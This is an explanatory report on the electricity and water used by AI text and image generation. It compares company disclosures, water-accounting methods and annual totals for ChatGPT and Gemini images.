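The carbon figure, unlike the 0.24 Wh energy figure, also depends on how emissions are counted. Google used "market-based" emissions of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which give a company credit for the clean energy it buys. Using the average for the grids where its data centres operate, 345 grams, would raise the electricity part of the carbon figure from 0.023 to 0.083 grams. Mytton considers the market-based method reasonable for a worldwide fleet but would like to see both.

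Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, objected in The Verge that Google's water figure leaves out indirect water. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Ren accused Google of withholding crucial information and that Google rejected the criticism. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, objects that talk of "hiding" implies a deliberate choice. Google did state in its paper that the figure covers cooling water, so a careful reader could see that indirect water was left out.

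Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that no independent party had verified the results when Google published them. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that the company was open to peer review. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and definitions, but not the power readings or the prompt count.

### OpenAI's and Mistral's figures

In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, quoted by Willison, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote of ChatGPT that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours", about what an efficient lightbulb uses in a couple of minutes. He did not say how the figure was calculated, what energy use it included or when the data were collected.

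The figure is plausible for text. Elsworth and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt. AI Energy Calculator's *Transparency · sources* cites a 2026 paper in the journal *Joule* by Oviedo and colleagues, who put the median for leading text models at 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. These estimates make a large error unlikely, but they can't show what OpenAI counted.

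Altman also didn't say whether "queries" included image requests. ChatGPT users were already making many images by then, so image requests may be part of the average. If they are, and 5% of queries produced an image, then images used at most 6.8 Wh each, even if the other queries used no energy. Most bench measurements are below that limit. If image requests are not part of the average, it can't be used to estimate their energy use.

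Journalists have still compared the energy used to generate images with the 0.34 Wh figure for an average ChatGPT request. heise's *AI Image Generators* reports that one image can take up to ten times as much, based on measurements by Iyengar and colleagues. The image figure covers only the AI chip, generating one picture at a time, while the ChatGPT figure may cover a whole data centre, so the true ratio for a commercial service could be quite different.

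In July 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environmental agency ADEME. Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token text answer from its chatbot, Le Chat. Unlike OpenAI, it stated the length of the answer, but gave no energy figure.

Mistral's carbon figure is not enough to calculate how much electricity the answer used. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used 3.3 Wh at Google's grid average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 12 Wh at Google's market-based figure of 94 grams. Mistral's electricity could be cleaner or dirtier than either. A life-cycle figure can also include emissions from making the equipment, in which case less than 1.14 grams would come from electricity.

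| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Median text prompt | "Average query", undefined | 400-token text answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Method | Measured on Google's own machines | Not given | Life-cycle assessment |

AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) warns against reading the table as a ranking, because Google's number is a median and OpenAI's is an average, and because OpenAI's users may ask for longer answers or more reasoning. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* concludes that none of the three companies gives enough detail for a valid comparison.

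### The missing number for images

As of December 2026, none of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI appears to have published how much energy its service uses to generate an image, although a figure could have gone unnoticed in a sustainability report. Even for text, Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* found in mid-2026 that only Google had a documented energy figure per prompt.

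OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.5 in September 2026 gave the number of images generated and the improvement in speed, but not the energy used. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the count had risen to 4 billion images a week in November. Without an energy figure from OpenAI, converting that count into electricity use requires assuming how much electricity each image uses.

The companies also withhold most of what an outsider would need to calculate energy and water use. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, used commercial models through the developers' own interfaces and reports that the providers don't disclose the hardware, the memory allocation or how they serve the models. Outsiders can observe only speed and price.

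### Inferring energy from speed

The calculation from speed looks simple:

energy per image = chips × watts per chip × seconds ÷ images made at once × overhead

An outsider can time a request but has to guess how much power each chip draws, how many chips share the job, and how many images they make at once. According to OpenAI, the faster version of its newest model, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. If each chip draws 700 watts, one chip working on one image for six seconds uses 4,200 joules, or 1.2 Wh. If eight chips share the job for the same time, the image takes 9.3 Wh. If one chip makes four images at once in that time, each takes 0.3 Wh. The energy per image therefore varies by a factor of 32 for the same six-second wait, before any overhead.

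Waiting time can mislead because it may include queuing, prompt checks and the transfer of the picture. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports response times for commercial models alongside the speed of open models on a single chip. The researchers give the commercial times for reference only and warn against comparing the two.

OpenAI reported that Images 2.5 had up to 50% lower latency, or waiting time, than Images 2.0, a figure that describes the best case, not the average. If the new model needs half as many passes through the network, it probably uses about half the energy. If OpenAI instead split each image across twice as many chips, the energy would stay about the same or rise slightly. Smaller batches would also shorten the wait but would usually increase the energy per image. A shorter queue wouldn't change the chip energy. OpenAI hasn't said which of these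 changes it made.

Know Your Compute, a website that lists the footprint of AI models, estimates energy use from hardware specifications and speed tests. Its page *GPT-4o Image Generation Environmental Impact* gives 4.5 Wh per image. Its page on GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI model, gives 3.8 Wh and describes that model as four times faster and 20% cheaper than GPT Image 1, the version of the GPT-4o generator for developers. If energy use had fallen in proportion to generation time, the later figure would be about 1.1 Wh. The site's estimate fell by only 16%, much closer to the change in price. The site labels its figures as estimates, but the decimal point makes them look like measurements. Its carbon figures are these estimates multiplied by a grid average, so they can't be used to check the energy figures.

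### Inferring energy from price

Price and speed often change by different amounts. Google's Nano Banana 2 was about four times faster than Nano Banana Pro and cost half as much. Energy use fell by 75% if it fell in proportion to generation time and by 50% if it fell in proportion to price, but it may have matched neither. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI GPT Images 2.5 delivers higher quality* (2026), citing the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI kept its price at $30 per million image tokens when it released the faster Images 2.5. The unchanged price doesn't show that energy use stayed the same, because a provider can keep a saving as profit.

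Prices also differ widely between companies for the same work. *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) describes a set of test jobs that cost $11.12 on OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, $3.45 on Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and $0.64 on Muse Image 1.0, another commercial model. The 17-fold gap between the highest and lowest prices is not a reliable measure of the difference in energy use, because the first two models charge by the token, while Muse charges the same for every image, however much computing it takes.

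An image's price can still suggest a rough ceiling on its energy use, assuming the provider charges at least the market rent for its chips. *Measured from the feed* gives rents of $0.0006 to $0.0022 per second for an H100-class chip. *ServImage* (2026), a benchmark based on commercial design work, lists about 1.6 cents per image for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 13.7 cents for OpenAI's GPT Image 1. At those rents, the Gemini price would cover 7 to 27 seconds on one chip, or 1.4 to 5.2 Wh at 700 watts. The GPT Image 1 price would cover 62 to 229 seconds, or 12 to 45 Wh.

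The actual energy could be far below those ceilings, because the price also has to cover staff, training, other equipment and profit. It could also be above them, because a company that owns its chips may pay less than the market rent, and one that wants to attract customers may sell images at a loss. Google designs its own AI chips, so the rent and power of an Nvidia chip may not apply to it. The 4.5 Wh estimate for OpenAI's generator is below the 12 to 45 Wh ceiling, as almost any bench measurement would be.

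Coignion and colleagues used prices to check the energy estimate behind their video model. The estimate, from an outside source, was 102 Wh for an eight-second clip from Seedance 1.5, a commercial generator. That corresponds to about 525 seconds on one H100, which costs $0.30 to $1.20 at market rents. A service that discloses its costs charges $0.072 to $1.50 for clips of five to eight seconds, so the estimate is consistent with its prices. However, almost any estimate would have passed this check, because at the same power and rents, the price of the cheapest clip could cover as little as 6 Wh of chip energy and the price of the most expensive as much as 486 Wh.

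## Why estimates of water per image differ so widely

Nobody appears to have metered the water used to make an AI image. Almost every published figure is an estimate of energy per request multiplied by a number of litres per kilowatt-hour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, give a formula that covers both on-site and indirect water. Their group includes Shaolei Ren, the critic of Google's water figure. For one image, the formula is:

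water = energy × (on-site rate + PUE × power-station rate)

Energy here means the electricity used by the computing equipment. The on-site rate is the data centre's WUE, and the power-station rate is the water that power stations consume per kilowatt-hour generated. The second term includes PUE because power stations also supply the electricity for cooling and other overhead.

Water per image is calculated by multiplying the energy per image by the water used per kilowatt-hour, so an error in either figure changes the result proportionally. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy estimates, gives a reference value of 1.2 Wh for one image, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh, but it has only four estimates for this task, from two sources. The water rates in common use run from about 1 to 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. The lowest energy and rate together give 0.7 millilitres per image, and the highest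 give about 130, so estimates can differ by a factor of nearly 180 even if nobody makes a mistake.

### Google's 0.26 millilitres

Elsworth and colleagues took the energy of the median Gemini text prompt, left out building overhead, and multiplied by the average on-site rate of Google's data centres:

0.22 Wh × 1.15 mL per Wh = 0.25 mL

Google reports 0.26 mL, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers. It gives 0.12 mL for the AI chips alone in its most efficient data centres, which is the same rate of water use per watt-hour applied to 0.10 Wh.

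The rate is an average over a year and many sites, so a prompt answered on a cold night gets the same water estimate as one answered on a hot afternoon.

OpenAI seems to have used a similar method. Sam Altman's figures of 0.34 Wh and 0.32 mL per query work out to 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to Google's on-site rate and well below the usual rates for power stations. He didn't say which water he counted, but it was probably only on-site water. Mistral published no energy figure, so nobody can check its 45 mL in the same way.

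### The UN University's 28.6 millilitres

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 report from the United Nations University's water institute, gives a much higher figure, specifically for images. It estimates that a typical AI image takes 2.9 Wh of electricity and 28.6 mL of water, which is 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. The report applies the same rate elsewhere, for example to convert 60 million kilowatt-hours for training GPT-4 into 592 million litres of water.

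This rate is a world average for generating electricity. Aczel and colleagues discuss cooling water as a local problem but don't include it in the 28.6 mL. Google's figure covers only cooling water at the data centre, so the two figures have no water in common. Applying different rates to the same 2.9 Wh image shows how much depends on this choice:

| Water counted | Litres per kWh | Water for a 2.9 Wh image |
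|---|---|---|
| On-site only, Google's average | 1.15 | 3.3 mL |
| On-site and power stations, US average from Li and colleagues | 4.2 | 12 mL |
| Power stations only, world average from Aczel and colleagues | 9.9 | 28.6 mL |

Adding Google's on-site water to the world average for power stations, with Google's PUE, would bring the total to about 35 mL.

Aczel and colleagues' figure of 2.9 Wh per image almost certainly comes from a 2023 bench study by Luccioni and colleagues, which reported a mean of 2.907 kWh per 1,000 images. Aczel and colleagues attribute their per-image estimates to "literature benchmarks" and list the study in their references. They also repeat two of its ratios, that generating an image takes 60 times as much energy as generating a short piece of text and 1,450 times as much as classifying a piece of text.

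The UN University's "typical" image is therefore based on a mean that was raised by one very energy-intensive model. Using the same study's median of 1.35 Wh would lower the water estimate to 13 mL, and using *TokWatt*'s reference value of 1.2 Wh would give 12 mL.

The 60-fold ratio doesn't fit the 0.42 Wh that Aczel and colleagues use for a ChatGPT prompt elsewhere in their report. By that figure, an image takes about seven times as much energy and water as a text prompt.

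### How hydropower raises the figure

Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to cool their steam. A hydroelectric plant returns water to the river after it passes through the turbines, but water evaporates from the reservoir behind the dam. Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, count the additional evaporation as water consumed by electricity generation.

This makes a large difference in countries with many dams. In the UN University's data, the water rates for Sweden, Switzerland, Canada and Brazil, which generate much of their electricity from hydropower, are 110% to 191% above the world average. The US rate is at least 43% below that average. A 2.9 Wh image would account for about 83 mL on Brazil's grid and no more than 16 mL on the US grid. Bioenergy also raises the world average, since its water footprint is more than 30 times that of coal.

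The choice of reference data can matter as much as the choice of country. Aczel and colleagues' rate for Sweden works out to about 21 litres per kilowatt-hour, while Li and colleagues use 6. Two researchers could therefore agree on the energy, the country and the kind of water to count, and still produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than three.

Some critics would leave reservoirs out of these estimates. Masley argues in *I might have found the specific way the "AI uses a bottle..."* that the same water would evaporate whether or not a data centre bought the electricity. He estimates that reservoirs account for about half of the water consumed per kilowatt-hour on the US grid. Leaving them out would lower the US figure for a 2.9 Wh image from 12 mL to about 7 mL. The effect is much larger in Washington State, which gets about 65% of its electricity from hydropower. Masley estimates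 that the water for one GPT-3 request there would fall from 47.5 to about 5.5 mL.

Scrimgeour (2026), a researcher at a New Zealand think tank, makes a related point about the UN University's report in *Is the AI water panic real?*. If a data centre stops using hydropower, the water in the reservoir either generates electricity for someone else or flows past unused. He goes too far in calling hydropower "non-consumptive", because reservoirs lose water to evaporation. But he and Masley are right that one more image hardly changes how much water evaporates behind an existing dam.

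Their argument is weaker for large and lasting growth in demand. If data centres take more of the available hydropower, other customers may have to rely on gas or nuclear plants that need cooling water, and governments may build new dams. A figure that includes reservoirs describes a share of the water lost to electricity generation, not how much water would be saved by not making a picture.

Confusing water withdrawal with consumption leads to still larger numbers. US power stations withdraw about 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour but consume only 3.1, since most of the water goes back to its source. Generating an image with 2.9 Wh of electricity therefore withdraws 127 mL and consumes 9 mL. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on AI and water, puts AI's "water footprint" at 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027, but that range is Li and colleagues' projection for withdrawal. They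 project consumption, which is what "water footprint" usually means, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion.

### The half-litre email

The most famous claim about AI and water is that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write a short email. The claim grew out of a lower estimate by Li and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 consumed 500 mL for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where the model ran.

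"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" assumes that each GPT-3 request uses 4 Wh, with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. The energy figure comes from an official estimate that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages. The paper combines this figure with the power usage effectiveness (PUE) and on-site water rates that Microsoft published for its data centres, and with separate data on water use at power stations. At the US average, one request uses 2.2 mL on site and 14.7 mL at power stations, or 16.9 mL in all, so half a litre covers about 30 requests.

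Li and colleagues called the 4 Wh figure conservative because tests on two large open models had implied 10 and 16 Wh. The companies' later disclosures of 0.24 and 0.34 Wh suggest 4 Wh is too high for current chatbots, though they describe newer systems. In *Overestimating AI's water footprint*, Mytton argued that Li's figures probably overstated consumption. He agreed with the paper's broader complaint that water gets too little attention and that data-centre operators have traditionally treated their water use as a trade secret.

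In September 2024, The Washington Post published *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, by Verma and Tan. According to Fortune's *How much water does AI use?*, the article put GPT-4's water consumption at 519 mL for a 100-word email. The Post credited Ren with the calculation and referred readers to the earlier paper for the method, but that paper's worked example used GPT-3, at 4 Wh per request.

According to Futurism, the Post reported that if one in ten working Americans used ChatGPT to write one email a week for a year, the emails would take 435 million litres of water and 121,517 megawatt-hours of electricity. That is 3.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary rate for the United States. The estimate differs from the earlier one because it puts the energy per email at about 140 Wh, 35 times the earlier assumption.

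Masley writes that Ren never explained the 140 Wh figure, and tries to reconstruct it from a podcast interview. In it, Ren said he had extrapolated from smaller open models to GPT-4, which was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Masley starts with 5.1 Wh for an email written by Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. He multiplies this by 26, the ratio of the two models' sizes, and gets 133 Wh.

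If that is what Ren did, the method had serious problems. According to leaked descriptions, GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model that used only about 280 billion parameters for each token, four times as many as Llama. The Llama measurement also came from a test set-up that was probably much less efficient than a commercial service. Masley concludes that the 140 Wh was 50 to 250 times too high. That range deserves little weight because it multiplies several uncertain corrections and depends partly on leaks. His simpler check is more persuasive. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so an email that used 140 Wh would need a whole server for 50 seconds, but these servers handle many requests at once.

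The claim then spread to images. Masley lists outlets that repeated it, including Newsweek in a February 2026 article about the backlash against AI caricatures. The half-litre estimate was for text from a model released in 2023, not for images. An image would have to use about 118 Wh to consume half a litre at Li and colleagues' US average for water use per unit of electricity, or 51 Wh at the UN University's higher rate. The highest bench measurement by Iyengar and colleagues, at deliberately wasteful settings, was 33.6 Wh. A demanding video clip could consume more than half a litre, as Aczel and colleagues estimate 4.1 litres for one that uses 415 Wh.

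In Li and colleagues' US average, 87% of the water was consumed off-site, in generating electricity. Many people who shared the claim assumed that all of it evaporated at the data centre.

### Whether to include the water used by power stations

Elsworth and colleagues describe their estimate of 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude below earlier ones, including the 50 mL at the top of Li and colleagues' range. Ren objects that the comparison is misleading because the 50 mL includes indirect water, Calma reports in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops of water*.

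He is right. The comparable number in his group's paper is 2.2 mL of on-site water, about eight times Google's figure. Google's prompt used about one-seventeenth as much energy, but Google's data centres consumed twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's US average.

Adding the indirect water consumed by power stations would raise Google's figure for a Gemini prompt to about 1 mL at Li and colleagues' US rate, or about 2.6 mL at the UN University's world average. Google's figure therefore leaves out roughly three-quarters or more of the total. Both totals are far below the 50 mL per prompt that ITdaily, citing Ren, reports when indirect consumption is included. That number matches his group's estimate for GPT-3 in the location with the highest water use, but a Gemini prompt could reach it only if power stations consumed about 200 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

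The best argument for counting the water power stations use is consistency. Google's carbon figure includes emissions from generating electricity, but its water figure leaves out the water used to generate it. Li and colleagues want companies to count the two in the same way. Meta already publishes its indirect water use, which was 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023.

A company can also lower its on-site figure by moving its water use elsewhere. In Li and colleagues' data, the data centres that Microsoft was building in India would use no water on site, but their projected PUE was 1.43, so cooling and other overhead would add 43% to the electricity used by the computing equipment. Counting off-site water, a GPT-3 request there would consume 19.7 mL, more than the US average of 16.9 mL.

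Google told ITdaily that Ren's research was "flawed" and that it wanted a "clear, measurable, and repeatable methodology" for comparing how AI services operate. It said general assumptions were suitable for high-level estimates but obscured precise comparisons. This concern is reasonable because an operator can meter its own water, while the water rate for a Swedish power station varies threefold depending on which reference is used. But uncertainty about indirect water is a reason to give a range, since leaving that water out amounts to counting it as zero. Google could publish on-site and indirect water separately.

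None of these estimates covers the water used to make the chips. In a 2025 BOOM interview, *We've Used the Internet for Decades. Why Is AI "Melting GPUs"?*, Ren said that many companies' "water-positive" claims cover only the data centre and ignore chip factories. Apple attributes 99% of its total water footprint to its supply chain, but Li and colleagues found too little public data to estimate the share for AI servers.

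### Place and season

The location of the data centre can change an image's water use more than the choice of accounting method, but the person asking for the image normally can't see which data centre will make it. The table applies Li and colleagues' data for Microsoft's data centres to a 2.9 Wh image. The power-station column includes evaporation from reservoirs.

| Location | On-site (mL) | Power stations (mL) | Total (mL) |
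|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Texas | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Virginia | 0.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Arizona | 4.7 | 17.0 | 21.7 |
| Washington State | 2.8 | 31.7 | 34.4 |

Washington has the highest total water use, largely because of its dams. Arizona has the highest on-site use and is also dry, so its 4.7 mL could matter more to local people than Washington's larger amount.

The on-site rate depends on the cooling design. A cooling tower evaporates water continuously and needs clean freshwater to prevent clogging and bacteria. A data centre cooled by outside air uses less over a year, but it needs water when the air is very dry or hotter than about 85°F (29°C). Dry coolers use none. Li and colleagues estimate that data centres that evaporate water use roughly 1 to 9 litres per kilowatt-hour. At 9 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 2.9 Wh image would take 26 mL of water at the data centre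 alone.

Annual averages hide the days when demand is highest. Suppose a data centre averages 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour over a year but evaporates water on only one day in ten. On those days it uses 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, and they are likely to be hot days when households and farms also want more water. The local utility must be able to supply that peak. Much of this water is drinking water. Nearly 80% of the water for Google's own data centres in 2023 was potable, according to the company's environmental report, which Li and colleagues cite.

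Many data centres are in places already short of water. ISACA's *AI's Environmental Impact Is Harder to Measure Than It Looks* cites a Bloomberg finding that about two-thirds of the US data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Worldwide, about 40% of data centres are in such areas.

Researchers can give a litre of water more weight where water is scarce. On that basis, the West and Southwest account for around 70% of the US data-centre industry's water-scarcity footprint but have only about 20% of its servers, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*. On-site water makes up more than 40% of the national scarcity footprint, compared with 13% of the unweighted water in Li and colleagues' US average. On-site use can therefore matter a great deal to the places that supply the water.

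Verma and Tan report that Google's data centres used nearly a quarter of the water available in The Dalles, Oregon, and that facilities run by companies including Microsoft used about 6% of the water in the district that serves West Des Moines, Iowa. In the Netherlands, according to Aczel and colleagues, a Microsoft complex consumed 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million litres. These totals cover all the work done in the buildings, and nobody has published the share that went to images.

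Local figures can be wrong too. Scrimgeour notes that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* described a data centre in Chile as using 1,000 times as much water as the local town. The government report behind the claim had confused litres with cubic metres.

Saving water on site usually takes more electricity. Google plans to use air cooling at new data centres in areas of high water stress, and Elsworth and colleagues expect on-site water use in those areas to approach zero as older equipment is retired. Whether this saves water overall depends on how much water the grid's power stations use. At Google's average rate of on-site water use and Li and colleagues' US average for power stations, giving up evaporative cooling saves water if it raises PUE by less than about 0.37. On Washington's grid, the limit is about 0.12. A dry town might still benefit beyond those limits if its electricity comes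 from a wetter region.

Timing the work involves a similar conflict between emissions and water use. Running it at midday can reduce emissions by using solar power, but cooling towers evaporate more water in the heat. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the carbon and water intensity of Virginia's electricity over five days in April 2022, so an operator that schedules work to cut emissions can't assume it is also saving water. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that fewer than a third of operators measure their WUE, so many could not check.

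## How many images people make, and what they add up to

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of AI images, according to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Image Generation Statistics 2026* (2026). The companies that run the generators publish their own counts, usually in a product announcement or an executive's post. The largest is OpenAI's, which passed 3 billion images a week in September 2026. At 2.9 Wh per image, a year at that rate would take about 450 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 450 million kilowatt-hours. That is roughly 0.09% of the electricity that the world's data centres use in a year.

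### OpenAI's counts

OpenAI added the GPT-4o image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Within days, social media filled with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. In *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*, Nolan (2025) reported that people were mainly using the tool for Ghibli-style memes and that OpenAI temporarily limited image requests to cope with demand.

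OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, soon posted that 130 million people had made more than 700 million images, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. That is about five images per person. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* gives the number as the total for the new image feature in all styles, though it is often reported as a count of Ghibli pictures. The "first week" was actually nine days, ending on 3 April, so people made an average of about 78 million images a day.

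The next big trend came in January 2026. *Every Time You Asked ChatGPT to Draw You* (Tag, 2026) describes users asking ChatGPT for a caricature based on everything it knew about them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a count for this trend.

After OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, users in India made more than a billion images with it in less than a month, according to Business Today, which quotes a post by Sam Altman. Most of the popular prompts were for amusement, such as anime portraits, sticker packs and travel collages. Others repaired old photographs or softened harsh lighting, which is closer to ordinary photo editing.

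The September 2026 count of more than 3 billion images a week works out to about 430 million a day, 5.5 times the rate during the Ghibli trend. Part of that growth comes from including images made through OpenAI's API, where the new generator was not yet available during the nine days of the first count. By November, OpenAI was reporting 4 billion a week.

### Google's counts

Google released its Nano Banana image model in August 2025. By 13 October, people had made more than 5 billion images with it in the Gemini app (Raisinghani, 2025, *Nano Banana is coming to Google Search, NotebookLM and Photos*). In May 2026, Google's chief executive put the total for all Nano Banana models at more than 50 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). In August 2026, Google reported a rate of more than 150 million images a day (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026).

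These counts seem inconsistent. If the first two cover the same products, people made 45 billion images in the 218 days between them, or about 206 million a day, which is well above the later rate of 150 million. The gap is more likely due to a difference in scope than a fall in use. The August 2026 figure is for Gemini, while Pichai counted images from the Nano Banana models, which Google had by then begun adding to Search and other products.

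Google doesn't separate casual images from the rest either. It presented the 150 million figure as evidence that small businesses like Gemini's creative features, and mentioned marketing materials as an example.

Gemini users made a billion images with Nano Banana Pro, the more capable model, in just under two months, according to 9to5Google's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images*. That is about 17 million a day, less than a tenth of the average for all Nano Banana models. Free users could make three Pro images a day before switching to the basic model, which allowed up to 100. Most casual images on Gemini therefore probably came from the basic model, so the energy used per image by the most capable generator would be a poor basis for estimating the total.

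Converting the counts to daily rates makes them easier to compare:

| Period | Images a day | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | 78 million | ChatGPT, nine days |
| August–October 2025 | At least 68 million | Nano Banana in the Gemini app |
| October 2025–May 2026 | About 206 million | Nano Banana models, from the difference between two totals |
| Spring 2026 | More than 33 million | ChatGPT Images 2.0, India only |
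| August 2026 | More than 150 million | Gemini |
| September 2026 | About 430 million | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API |
| November 2026 | About 570 million | OpenAI's later count |

### The 1980s portraits and "34 million images a day"

In early September 2026, AI portraits with big hair, disco lighting and film grain spread across Instagram. The News International's *Instagram's ChatGPT '80s photo trend goes viral* (2026) reported that almost everyone was making them with ChatGPT, although Hindustan Times' *1980s AI photo trend* (2026) also mentions Gemini. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have said how many people made. OpenAI published its count of 3 billion a week on 8 September, while the trend was still spreading, so the count probably reflects ordinary use more than the trend.

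Claims about the environmental impact spread along with the portraits. Kerala Kaumudi's *'Our GPUs are melting'* (2026) reported that people generate 34 million AI images a day, that the water used to make a year's images could fill 200 Olympic pools, and that each image uses 0.04 to 2 litres.

The 34 million comes from Everypixel Journal's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, a blog estimate from August 2023. Everypixel added up the images made since OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022, got more than 15 billion, and divided by the number of days. About 80% of that total was for Stable Diffusion, mostly for models that people had downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Nobody counts the images made with downloaded models, so Everypixel estimated them by applying usage trends from Midjourney, another image generator. Its Midjourney figure was also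 an estimate, based on about 30 jobs per second.

Everypixel acknowledged these limits and called the total a rough estimate. People still quote it as a current figure, but by September 2026 OpenAI's count alone was more than 12 times as high, and a few months earlier users in India had made about as many images a day with a single product.

Other coverage of the trend was more careful. Mathrubhumi used the UN University's estimates for a typical image, but explained that the real figure varies by model and data centre and that someone may generate several portraits before finding one they like.

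### A year of images at three energy values

The annual total is a simple multiplication:

annual energy = images per week × 52 × energy per image

Three billion images a week is 156 billion a year. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its energy use per image, so the table uses three scenarios, none of them measured on ChatGPT. The low value is typical of an efficient open model, the middle one is the average from a 2023 bench study, which the UN University adopted, and the high one is close to the energy use of the heaviest model in that study.

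| Scenario | Energy per image | Energy per year | Average load | Share of all data-centre electricity | Share of AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 Wh | 47 GWh | 5 MW | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Middle | 2.9 Wh | 450 GWh | 52 MW | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| High | 10 Wh | 1,560 GWh | 178 MW | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The average load is the year's energy divided by 8,760 hours. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts.

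The table calculates shares from a total of 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or 1,000 GWh each) for all data centres in 2025. This total comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of it, about a third, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, which summarises the same IEA research. That is an imperfect measure of AI's share, since the line between AI-focused and ordinary data centres isn't always clear.

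The choice of total for data-centre electricity makes little difference. UN University's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the report by Aczel and colleagues, gives 448 TWh for 2025, which would raise the middle share from 0.09% to 0.10%. The table also compares a 2026 image count with 2025 electricity use. Data-centre use grew by 17% in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would lower the middle share to 0.08%. The energy per image matters much more, changing the result by a factor of 33 between the low and high scenarios.

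With OpenAI's November count of 4 billion images a week, all the totals rise by a third. The middle scenario becomes about 600 GWh a year, or 0.12% of data-centre electricity.

The total for the Ghibli period was much smaller. At the same three values, 700 million images would have used 0.2, 2 or 7 GWh. The middle total, 2 GWh, is an average load of about 9 MW over the nine days, or 0.02% of what data centres used in that time. Even if all of those images were in the Ghibli style, the trend used less energy than two days of image generation at OpenAI's September 2026 rate.

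### The water total

The water total depends on the same energy scenarios and on which water is counted. The table below applies Google's average on-site rate of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour and the UN University's world average for power stations, 9.9 litres:

| Scenario | On-site water per year | Power-station water per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Wh per image | 54 million litres | 460 million litres |
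| 2.9 Wh per image | 520 million litres | 4.5 billion litres |
| 10 Wh per image | 1.8 billion litres | 15.4 billion litres |

In the middle scenario, the two columns add up to about 5.4 billion litres of water a year, with Google's building overhead included. For the Ghibli period, the same scenario gives 2.3 million litres on site and 20 million at power stations.

Images account for the same share of data centres' power-station water as of their electricity, because the calculation assumes the same amount of water per unit of electricity for images as for everything else. On-site water is different because its effects are local. The 520 million litres in the middle scenario is about six times what the Microsoft complex in the Netherlands consumed in 2021. Spread over dozens of sites, it would add little at each. If one dry district supplied a large part of it, the effect could be serious,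 but OpenAI doesn't publish where it generates images.

These figures also provide a check on the claim about Olympic pools. A pool 50 metres long, 25 metres wide and 2 metres deep holds 2.5 million litres. At 34 million images a day and 0.04 litres each, a year's images would take about 500 million litres, enough to fill 200 pools. The 0.04 litres is reasonable for an estimate that covers both cooling and electricity generation, since the middle scenario gives about 0.035. But the image count is out of date. OpenAI's images alone would fill more than 2,000 pools in the middle scenario, so the claim probably understates the total.

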